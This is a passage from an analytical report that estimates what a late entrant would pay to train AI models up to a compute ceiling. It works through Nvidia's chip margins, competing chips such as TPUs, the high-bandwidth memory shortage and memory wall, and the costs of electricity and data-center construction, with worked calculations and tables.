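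At the reported selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, Nvidia's margin on the chip is 79% to 84%, excluding the costs of research, software, networking and servers. Its margin on the products it sells is probably lower, since most of these chips reach customers inside servers and racks, whose other components likely have lower margins.

Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Gross margin is calculated before subtracting the cost of research and sales staff, but those costs explain little of the price. Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion, or 8% of its $115.8 billion revenue, which left 67% of revenue as operating profit.

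### What a lower margin would do to prices

The price follows from the production cost and the margin:

price = production cost / (1 − margin)

At a 50% margin, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $6,400 / 0.5 = $12,800, a 2.7-fold drop from about $35,000 now. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, the same saving would otherwise take ln 2.7 / ln 1.49 = 2.5 years.

Some chips already sell at margins near or below 50%. S&P Global (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin on gaming products at 58% in the quarter to July 2026. Morgan Stanley expects Google to earn a 30% margin on sales of its TPUs, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). The table applies these margins to the B200.

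| Gross margin | Price of a B200 | Times cheaper than $35,000 | Years of progress at 49% a year | Years of progress at 22% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (Nvidia's gaming products) | $15,400 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 50% | $12,800 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 30% (estimate for TPU sales) | $9,100 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 0% | $6,400 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

These figures overstate what a buyer would save on a working cluster, because Nvidia earns less on the other parts. If the company's overall margin fell from 74.8% to 50%, its prices would halve, equivalent to about 1.7 years of progress at 49% a year. In the reference case, the chips for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $65 million instead of $130 million. Nvidia could sustain that margin, since on the same sales volume it would still make about $29 billion in gross profit each quarter, three times its operating expenses.

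The estimate also depends on the price of memory, which has risen. If high-bandwidth memory cost twice what Epoch AI assumes, a B200 would cost about $10,000 to make and sell for $20,000 at a 50% margin.

A margin cut can't be repeated the way hardware progress can. It lowers the price per operation once, and if the margin then stays constant, the price falls only as fast as the production cost. A company that has cut its margin from 80% to 50% could halve its price from there only by giving up its whole margin. By contrast, twenty years of 49% annual gains would make a fixed amount of computing speed about 2,900 times cheaper. Nvidia could also raise its margin again later, which would undo the saving.

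### Why the margin stays high

Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, so cutting prices would only lose it money. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, expects supply to fall short of demand at least until the end of the fiscal year that closes in early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. (In November she also became interim chief executive.)

Nvidia has also reserved much of the memory and packaging capacity that competitors need, including those with cheaper designs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and factory capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. In its B200 estimate, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 63% to 70% of TSMC's capacity for the kind of packaging AI chips need.

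Software and networking also keep customers with Nvidia. 雷科技's *Google开卖TPU，大厂想要靠AI芯片生产“低价token”*, an opinion piece, argues that customers pay for a tested system that includes CUDA (Nvidia's programming software), code libraries and the links between chips. It also argues that switching is especially risky for training, where many teams have years of experience with Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei over several versions before it announced that a new model could be trained on Huawei's chips.

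A late entrant has less old code to abandon than an established lab, but it depends more on other people's software, such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM. If it chose cheaper chips from another supplier, it might lose part of the saving through lower utilization.

A falling margin doesn't always mean lower prices. Nvidia expects its gross margin to drop to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, because it is paying more for components while filling orders at prices agreed earlier. It plans new prices for the following fiscal year, when it expects the margin to recover to 72% or 73%. Nvidia had little reason to cut prices in 2026, and Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that some customers have already received notice of price increases of more than 15% for AI servers.

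### Competing chips

Google and Amazon already appear to have much cheaper chips. The table shows Epoch AI's scores for four chips in the last quarter of 2025 and the price it used for each.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | what customers pay |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | what customers pay |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | close to what Amazon pays its manufacturing partners |
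| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | close to what Google pays its manufacturing partners |

The TPU v6e has 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar in this table, but that excludes any profit for Google. The TPU's score drops to 4.1 with a 30% margin for Google, and to 1.5, below the GB200's, with a 75% margin like Nvidia's. If Nvidia sold the B200 GPUs in a GB200 at production cost, the GB200 would score about 9. Most of the TPU's lead therefore seems to come from Nvidia's margin, not from cheaper hardware.

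In 2026 Google began selling TPUs for use in customers' own data centers, after previously offering them only through its cloud (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026) says TPUs cost about 30% less than Nvidia's GPUs and process data at a competitive rate. If their speed is the same, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing, which equals about eleven months of progress at 49% a year. The head of Google's cloud business claims a much larger advantage, 2.7 times better prices for training, but ServerNews, which reports the claim, gives no details of the comparison.

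A newcomer would struggle to get TPUs at either price. Google says every available TPU is already under contract, and shortages of memory and manufacturing capacity limit how many more it can supply. Its customers are also very large. Anthropic, for example, has an option to buy up to $150 billion worth of TPUs between 2028 and 2031.

Even a rich customer may be slow to switch chip suppliers. The trading firm Jump Trading tried TPUs for several years before signing a larger contract, and it still trains mainly on Nvidia GPUs, although its technology chief says TPUs work very well for some tasks. Google has tried to make switching easier by selling more than the chip. Customers buy a complete system that includes networking, storage and software, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026).

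Other suppliers have put less pressure on Nvidia's prices so far. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips through its cloud and intends to make them more broadly available in late 2027, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). AMD, like Nvidia, sells GPUs to outside customers, and Oracle's cloud offers both companies' chips. Epoch AI's published table combines AMD's GPUs with Huawei's chips and most of Google's TPUs, so it doesn't show whether AMD is cheaper. Huawei competes mainly in China, and Nvidia assumes no sales of data-center computing chips there in its forecasts.

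OpenAI and Anthropic are also developing their own chips. On Nvidia's November earnings call, an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share against customers' own chips, and Kress avoided the question. Competition hasn't lowered Nvidia's margin yet, which is slightly higher than the 73.4% of a year earlier. Google, Amazon and AMD are short of the same memory and factory capacity as Nvidia, so for now they would gain little from a price war.

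### What a late entrant would pay

Large buyers probably pay less per chip. Epoch AI notes that prices vary with customer, volume and timing, but sellers don't publish their discounts. Amazon's cloud business plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, according to CIO Dive. A state that wanted only the 320 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would have no bargaining power. It would probably buy from a server maker, which would add its own profit margin.

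When a customer orders may matter more than its size, because Nvidia is honouring old orders at the old prices, while a late entrant would pay the new ones.

Still, a price difference of this kind wouldn't keep a late entrant out for long. Paying 20% more for the 320 GPUs would add $2.6 million to a purchase of $13 million. Hardware progress of 49% a year would make up for that in less than six months, and progress of 22% a year would do so in eleven. Getting any chips at all is the bigger obstacle during a shortage, though smaller buyers do seem to get them. Nvidia's sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the quarter to October. Many of those customers are neoclouds.

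Renters pay Nvidia's margin too, since it is part of the cloud company's costs. Nvidia also has $32 billion in agreements with neoclouds that give it a share of rental revenue above a guaranteed minimum, so it profits when rents rise on chips it has already sold.

### How a compute cap might change margins

A compute cap would reduce demand for the largest clusters, where Nvidia's networking advantage probably matters most. 雷科技 argues that AI companies ignored the cost of chips while racing to overtake or catch up with rivals. Once nobody could legally train a larger model, labs would have more reason to save money and more time to move their software to cheaper chips.

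Nvidia has committed to buy $203 billion worth of parts and capacity in the fiscal year that ends in early 2028, and $92 billion in the year after. If orders fell sharply, Nvidia might prefer to sell the chips at a much lower margin than to keep them in a warehouse. Prices could then fall by half or more within a year or two, just after a cap took effect.

As with rents, the effect would be much weaker if demand for running trained models stayed high. A cap at 10^24 FLOP, with strict monitoring of chips, would probably reduce Nvidia's sales far more than one at 10^27.

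Drafters of a cap should allow for a possible collapse in margins when they estimate how long training up to the ceiling will stay expensive. If Nvidia's prices halved, every late entrant would reach the ceiling about 1.7 years earlier with hardware progress of 49% a year, or 3.4 years earlier at 22%. Lower profits might also lead chip companies to spend less on research, which would slow the improvement of later chips.

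## Memory supply and the memory wall

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip's processor, accounts for almost half the production cost of Nvidia's B200, and analysts expect its average price to more than double in 2027. An increase of that size would make a B200 about 9% more expensive if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, and about 50% more expensive if it kept its percentage margin. This would delay a late entrant from reaching the compute ceiling by between a few months and two years. The memory shortage is unlikely to stop it permanently, because a training run needs only a small part of the memory that comes with its chips.

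### How manufacturers build HBM

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, comes as chips that lie side by side on a circuit board, some distance from the processor. An HBM unit is a stack of 8 or 12 DRAM chips, or dies, on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. Metal-filled vertical holes through the dies carry power and data up and down the stack. TSMC places the stack right next to the processor on a thin slice of silicon wiring. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count over 1,000 wires between the processor and each stack of the HBM3E generation, which the B200 uses. Each wire is fairly slow, but the wires to all its stacks together let a B200 read 8 trillion bytes (8 TB) per second.

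The vertical connections take up silicon that could otherwise store data. SK hynix, a Korean manufacturer, fits 0.296 gigabits on a square millimetre of ordinary DDR4 memory but only 0.16 on its HBM3, so HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area per bit before manufacturing losses. Losses are also higher, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks work but only 89% of 12-layer ones. Patel and colleagues think bonding is a smaller problem than the yield of the dies themselves, which must carry power to every layer above them.

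HBM takes three to four times as many wafers in total as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, cited in Sean (2026), *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. Given the difference in density, a factor of three would mean that the share of bits that turn out good is about 60% as high for HBM as for ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's supply forecasts, reported in iTiger's *TrendForce Forecasts Sustained DRAM Shortage*, imply a slightly lower factor of about 2.9, with HBM taking 22% of the three largest manufacturers' DRAM wafers in 2026 and supplying 9% of all DRAM bits. The factor is unlikely to fall soon, because the next generation, HBM4, has many more connections and so needs larger dies. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) expected this to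 add over 30% to the price.

SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. They also took 87% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). HBM is made from DRAM, so a newcomer would first need a competitive DRAM business. It would then need the special tools that form the vertical connections and a way to deliver power up the stack, and each manufacturer keeps its power delivery design secret. Even Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, had lower HBM yields than its two rivals in 2025.

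The tools for making HBM also have few suppliers. Until late 2024, SK hynix bought all its HBM bonding machines from one Korean company, Hanmi. When SK hynix placed an order with a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's factories, and Patel and colleagues estimated that SK hynix would have run out of working machines within months. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. Chinese companies are trying to build their own HBM industry, but US export controls limit the tools they can buy.

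### How memory limits training

The "memory wall" is the growing gap between how fast chips compute and how fast memory can supply them with data. At the rates Epoch AI found, computing speed grows 20-fold in a decade, while memory bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can read each second) grows less than sixfold.

Memory per chip has also grown slowly. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has 80 gigabytes (GB), and the GB300 of 2025 has 288 GB per GPU, or 3.6 times as much. Over the same five years, 16-bit computing speed rose eightfold and bandwidth fourfold. The next table divides each chip's peak speed by its bandwidth to show how many operations it could perform in the time it takes to read one byte.

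| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte, 16-bit | Operations per byte, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 | 2.0 | 150 | no 8-bit training circuits |
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 300 | 590 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 192 | 8 | 310 | 625 |
| Vera Rubin (per GPU) | 288 | 22 | 180 | 800 |

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth stopped growing after the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and Rubin's much faster memory narrows it. But the gap is wider than ever in 8-bit arithmetic, which gives Rubin most of its advantage.

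Whether this matters depends on how much arithmetic the work needs for each byte it reads. In a typical step, a chip multiplies a square table of d × d weights by a batch of b tokens (pieces of text), each represented by d numbers. That takes 2d²b operations. The chip reads the weights and the batch and writes a result as large as the batch, and at two bytes per number this moves 2d² + 4db bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

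operations per byte = d × b / (d + 2b)

When a chip generates an answer for one user, b is 1 and the chip performs about one operation per byte. An H100 could perform 300, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. When it trains on 8,192 tokens at once with d = 4,096, it performs about 1,600 operations per byte, and arithmetic speed limits it. For this d, the limit on an H100 changes from memory to arithmetic at a batch of about 350 tokens, which training runs easily exceed.

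Training includes some steps that do little arithmetic, such as adding two arrays or updating the weights. Suppose these steps make up 0.1% of all operations and each operation in them needs one byte of memory traffic. On an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take 30% as long as everything else, so the chip would reach at most 77% of its peak speed. A Rubin GPU in 8-bit arithmetic would reach at most 56%. The 0.1% share is only illustrative, but the comparison shows how newer chips can lose more of their peak speed to memory.

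Post-training is more exposed to this limit because much of it now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. If a GPU generates 64 answers at once, the formula gives about 62 operations per byte, a fifth of what an H100 could do. The chip also has to reread the earlier part of each answer, which slows it further. The reference case's $190,000 for 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, is therefore probably too low for a developer who relies on reinforcement learning.

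Developers can always get more bandwidth by using more chips, and the industry has done so. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips grew by a factor of 4 to 4.5 each year. But developers who add chips to a training run only for their memory also pay for computing speed they don't use.

### Who buys the memory

Memory's share of the cost of AI chips has risen as a result. Epoch AI estimated what the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spend on the parts of their chips. Memory rose from 52% of this spending in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while the shares for logic dies, packaging and other parts all fell. Uncertainty about memory prices alone gives ranges of 48% to 56% for the first figure and 60% to 67% for the second. These ranges don't overlap, but they would if all four costs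 were off by the maximum in opposite directions.

The four companies' spending on parts grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The B200's memory share is lower, at 45%, partly because newer chips carry more memory.

In 2025 these four companies also bought over 90% of the world's HBM by value and over 90% of TSMC's advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. AI companies could get more of those wafers by outbidding the phone and computer industries, which use most of them. They couldn't do the same for HBM, because it had few other buyers.

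Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the tighter limit during 2025 after TSMC expanded its packaging lines. All three memory manufacturers were effectively sold out, and some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines.

### The shortage of 2026

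Ordinary DRAM became expensive before HBM did. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that Counterpoint, another market research firm, put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier. Manufacturers shipped about 4% more bits than in the previous quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). Higher prices explain most of the increase in revenue. The average gigabit sold for $1.90, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the boom.

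HBM prices, by contrast, fell at first. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports that they were lower in the second quarter than a year earlier because existing HBM3E became cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. Manufacturers usually sell HBM on longer contracts, so its price changes slowly. TrendForce put the 2026 average at $1.67 per gigabit, or about $13 per GB. That made HBM cheaper per bit than the average DRAM, although it takes about three times as many wafers to make the same number of bits.

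TrendForce estimates that server memory overtook HBM in revenue per wafer early in 2026, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). That gives manufacturers a strong reason to raise HBM prices. TrendForce expects the average HBM price to reach $3.70 per gigabit in 2027, or about $30 per GB. Part of the increase comes from buyers moving to newer memory, but the newer memory is also getting more expensive. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌* (2026) puts HBM4 at $2.05 per gigabit in 2026 and $3 to $5.50 in 2027.

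Buyers can't get all the memory they want by paying more. 鲍's *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄* (2026) relays a report that the three manufacturers had allocated all their 2027 DRAM and HBM capacity by August, and that buyers typically received 60% to 70% of what they had asked for. The head of Micron's Japanese business later put the figure for Micron's customers at about 50%, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). Micron's first new factory in Idaho should start producing wafers in mid-2027, but Counterpoint expects most of the major new factories only in 2028.

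Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years. SK hynix expects it to last through 2030. Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026 and, according to ABC Money's *Micron's Memory Supply Shortage to Persist to 2028, Buyback Returns* (2026), can't yet see when supply will catch up. TrendForce's main scenario has ordinary DRAM prices levelling off in the second half of 2027 and falling in 2028, as Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026) reports. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, expects the price to fall from $16 per GB in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* (2026). A Beijing consultancy expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow considerably in 2027, Chiang (2026) reports in *Sigmaintell*.

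Digitec's *Trendforce* explains some of the disagreement. The manufacturers gave their forecasts in September and October, before there were signs that Chinese cloud companies were ordering less and that Nvidia might reduce its support for smaller clouds. Talk of scarcity also helps the manufacturers when they negotiate prices. TrendForce's forecast covers only ordinary DRAM, whereas the manufacturers were describing the whole market, including HBM.

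HBM will probably stay expensive through 2027, because buyers have already committed to most of that supply. Prices in 2028 are much harder to predict. Earlier memory booms ended when new factories opened, but this time customers have signed longer contracts. Micron expects its multi-year agreements, under which customers pay whether or not they take the memory, to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Those contracts would slow a fall in prices.

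### What expensive memory adds to the price of a chip

If the price of the B200's 192 GB of HBM rose from about $15 per GB to $32, the level that Counterpoint expects for HBM4, the memory would cost

192 × ($32 − $15) = $3,264

more per chip. The effect on buyers depends on how Nvidia sets its price. The delays below are the years of hardware progress needed to make up for the increase, starting from a price of $35,000 and a production cost of $6,400.

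| Nvidia's response | New price | Increase | Delay at 49% a year | Delay at 22% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the extra cost, dollar for dollar | $38,300 | 9% | 0.2 years | 0.4 years |
| Keeps its percentage margin | $52,900 | 51% | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |

Nvidia's plans seem to fall between the two. It expects its company-wide gross margin after its next price rise to be only about two points below the October 2026 level, whereas adding just the extra memory cost to the B200's price would cut that chip's margin by seven points. The increases of more than 15% for some AI servers also fall between 9% and 51%.

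The example applies an HBM4 price to a chip with older memory, so it overstates the effect of memory prices on the B200's cost. Samsung's HBM3E sold for about $12 per GB in October 2026. The calculation fits Rubin better because Rubin uses HBM4. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB, and a rise from the 2026 price of about $16 per GB to $32 would add $4,500, or 8% of the $55,000 that Morgan Stanley expects large customers to pay.

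The ordinary memory around the GPUs may cost more than their HBM. Each central processor in a Rubin rack comes with 1.5 TB of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to Counterpoint. A rack has 36 of these processors and 72 GPUs, so there is 750 GB of DRAM per GPU. That would cost about $11,400 at the third quarter's average DRAM price, compared with about $4,700 for a Rubin GPU's HBM at 2026 prices. Developers who only want to train models have less use for ordinary memory than companies that run AI agents, so they could save money by buying servers with less of it.

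TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that memory and storage chips will account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total capital spending grows by 50%. On those figures, spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. The forecast dates from August and may prove too high, but it suggests that higher memory prices could use up all of the growth in these companies' budgets that year.

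### How much memory a run at the ceiling needs

Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two hold the weight, two hold the current adjustment to it, and twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steer later adjustments. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters, which requires 1.5 TB of memory. The 320 H100s that would finish the run in 90 days have 25.6 TB, 17 times as much. Training also stores intermediate results, but a team can reduce those by processing less text at once.

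Higher ceilings leave even more memory to spare. Under the same rule, the parameter count grows with the square root of the FLOP, while the number of chips needed to finish in 90 days grows in proportion to the FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need 46 TB for its parameters, and its chips would have 25,600 TB. Memory capacity limits only runs that use a handful of chips. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored have 1.3 TB, slightly too little for the 91-billion-parameter model.

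A team with that little memory could choose a smaller model and train it on more text. Training an 11-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens also takes about 10^24 FLOP, but needs only 0.2 TB for the parameters. The smaller model would probably be somewhat less capable than the larger one, though cheaper to run.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need more memory for the same FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The number of operations depends on the 37 billion, but all 671 billion have to fit in memory. They take up almost 11 TB, which was only 7% of the memory on DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs. These models can also run into the bandwidth limit, because each expert processes only a few of the tokens in a batch. Developers avoid this by collecting the tokens for each expert from many GPUs, which increases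 network traffic.

Developers can also save memory by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, moving the running averages to ordinary memory, or discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Recalculation counts towards a compute ceiling. Recalculating everything would add two operations to the usual six, so the same model would use a third more FLOP, but teams normally recalculate only a small part.

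Older and slower memory would be enough for most of this work. The A100's HBM2E is slower than the H100's memory, but the chip also computes more slowly, so it has more bandwidth for each operation. Chip companies are also considering cheaper memory for new products. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering stacks with 8 layers instead of 12, or HBM4 instead of the faster HBM4E, for its planned Rubin Ultra. An 8-layer stack holds a third less data, but it has as many wires as a 12-layer stack of the same generation, so it can be just as fast.

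That is a good trade for training. 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects 8-layer stacks to cost 10% to 20% more per gigabit in 2027, because fewer layers share the cost of the base die. Each stack would still be 20% to 27% cheaper, and the same supply of HBM would be enough for up to 50% more GPUs.

A late entrant also needs only a small share of the world's HBM supply. Manufacturers sold about $35 billion of HBM in 2025, or roughly 2.3 billion GB at $15 per GB. The chips for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP hold about 0.001% of that amount, and those for a run of 10^27 FLOP hold about 1%. A state that can find a seller or a cloud company for a few hundred GPUs won't be stopped by the HBM shortage, although it may have to wait behind customers who signed contracts earlier.

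Memory could slow late entrants for longer only if its price stayed high for decades. Suppose the rest of the hardware kept getting cheaper, while memory stayed at $32 per GB and chips kept the H100's 80 GB for every 10^15 FLOP/s. The memory would then cost $0.8 million for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP and $820 million for one of 10^27, compared with total hardware costs today of $13 million and $13 billion. A university could still afford the memory at the lower ceiling, but many states and most firms could not at the higher one. However, training uses so little of this memory that chip designers would have a strong reason to include less.

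## Electricity, grid connections and data-center construction

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run. In the reference case, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about $1 million of electricity, roughly 5% of the cost of renting the chips. Getting enough power to one place can be harder than paying for it. At 10^24 FLOP, a late entrant needs about half a megawatt and can probably find it without building anything. At 10^26 FLOP, it needs about 50 megawatts, and a new grid connection of that size can take years.

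### Power and energy at each ceiling

Assume that each H100 in use draws 1.4 kilowatts on average, including its share of the server and of the cooling. Then

average load = GPU-hours × 1.4 kW / hours in the run

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.94 million GPU-hours and uses 9.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, which costs $970,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over 90 days, the average load is 4.5 megawatts (MW).

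| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run | Average load | Connection needed at peak | Electricity bill | Average load if the run takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | 0.65 MW | $97,000 | 0.11 MW |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 6.5 MW | $970,000 | 1.1 MW |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | 65 MW | $9.7 million | 11 MW |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 450 MW | 650 MW | $97 million | 110 MW |

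The 1.4 kW is consistent with measurements. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that servers with eight H100s drew no more than 76% of the manufacturer's specified 10.2 kW during training, even in demanding jobs. That is 0.97 kW per GPU. Network switches and other equipment outside the servers add about 14%, according to Epoch AI. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that cooling and electrical losses add another 14.5% in the average US data center for AI. In a less efficient one, they add perhaps 40%. The total is 1.3 to 1.5 kW per GPU.

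A utility has to be able to supply enough power for every server to run at its full rating on a hot day. With the 40% allowance for cooling and losses, that comes to about 2 kW per GPU, which is the basis for the fourth column.

The Swiss model Apertus offers a rough check on the reference case. The paper *Apertus* estimates that the chips used 5 GWh to perform 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding the network and cooling. Applying the allowances of 14% and 14.5% for these would raise the total to 6.5 GWh, compared with 6.6 GWh in the reference case. The close match is partly luck, because the Swiss run used about twice as many GPU-hours per operation, but each chip drew much less power.

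Spreading a training run over a longer period leaves the energy bill unchanged and lowers the power load in proportion. A 10^25 FLOP run that takes a year instead of 90 days needs about 790 GPUs and 1.1 MW. The smaller cluster also breaks down less often, but the developer gets the model nine months later.

Xu and colleagues estimate that the logged production runs of Apertus 1.5 used about 1.1 GWh and the whole project, including experiments, about 5 GWh. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the project's electricity would cost only about $500,000. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* lists similar industrial rates for two middle-income countries, 11 cents in Brazil and 9 cents in Mexico.

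### Electricity as a cost floor

Electricity sets a minimum cost for a training run that a price war between chip makers or a glut of chips wouldn't lower. Even with 3,200 free H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP would use $1 million of electricity. US electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s after inflation, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The electricity bill for a fixed run therefore falls only as chips do more operations per unit of energy. If the chip cost per operation falls faster than the energy used per operation, electricity's share of the total cost grows.

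It isn't clear that falling hardware prices raise electricity's share of training costs. *To Store or To Regenerate* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the price and energy use of the same data-center GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic. The price of a given speed fell about 30% a year and the energy per operation about 31%, so electricity's share would stay about the same. Epoch AI likewise finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed.

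Electricity's share of the rental cost, now 5%, grows only if price-performance rises 49% a year, the faster rate that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, and operations per watt rise more slowly. The next table shows how long that growth would take under four estimates of the gain in operations per watt.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in operations per watt | Years until electricity is 20% of the cost | Years until it is half |
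|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center GPUs since 2016 | 45% | 55 | 105 |
| Leading AI chips | 40% | 25 | 47 |
| Whole supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 34% | 14 | 28 |
| A100 (2020) to B200 (2024) | 31% | 12 | 22 |

The first row repeats the 31% yearly fall that Zheng and colleagues found. The second comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The third, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is probably the best guide to a real site because it includes the building's power use.

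The last row is calculated from chips in Zheng and colleagues' data. Energy per trillion FLOP fell from 14.14 joules on the P100 (2016) to 1.28 on the A100 (2020), then only to 0.44 on the B200. Much of the early drop came from the one-time introduction of tensor cores.

Efficiency gains may have slowed further since then. According to figures from Chu and colleagues, Vera Rubin at full power does no more 16-bit operations per watt than Blackwell, though it does 1.5 to 2.1 times as many 8-bit operations per watt. But chip designers now have a strong reason to save power. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total ownership cost, because companies struggle to secure electricity for new data centers.

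The floor that electricity sets on training costs also falls as hardware becomes more efficient. Even in the last row, by the time electricity made up half the cost, the bill for 10^25 FLOP would have dropped from $970,000 to under $3,000. If price-performance grows only 22% a year, as it did from GB200 racks to Rubin racks, all four efficiency trends outpace it and electricity's share shrinks.

### What the building costs

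A late entrant that rents chips leaves the building and power supply to the cloud company, but one that owns its chips has to house them. Epoch AI estimates that the building, land and utility works cost $12 million per megawatt of IT power, the capacity available to the computers themselves. The 3,200 GPUs for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP need 4.7 MW at their full rating, so the site would cost about $56 million on top of $130 million for the GPUs.

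A building outlasts several generations of chips, so its cost per run is much lower. Spread over 15 years, it comes to 13 cents per GPU-hour, within the 25 cents that the earlier example of an owner's costs allowed for the building, cooling and maintenance. But the owner has to pay for the building before training starts.

Prices differ widely between countries. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026) reports an index by the project-management company Turner & Townsend, which covers 62 markets. The average is $12.06 per watt in North America, $12.76 in Europe and $9.93 in the Middle East. The Standard's *Asia emerges as data center hotspot, Japan ranks priciest for construction* lists $18.28 for Tokyo, the most expensive market, $15.93 for Zurich and $6.83 for Mumbai. The last two give these costs for the sites of 90-day runs:

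| Ceiling (FLOP) | IT power | Cost in Mumbai | Cost in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.47 MW | $3.2 million | $7.4 million |
| 10^25 | 4.7 MW | $32 million | $74 million |
| 10^26 | 47 MW | $320 million | $740 million |
| 10^27 | 470 MW | $3.2 billion | $7.4 billion |

These figures exclude land and the grid connection. They also describe conventional air-cooled data centers, whereas sites built for AI cost around 10% more in the United States, largely because of their cooling. The benchmark is a 60 MW project, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a half-megawatt hall. A late entrant would do better to rent a hall that small or fit it into an existing building.

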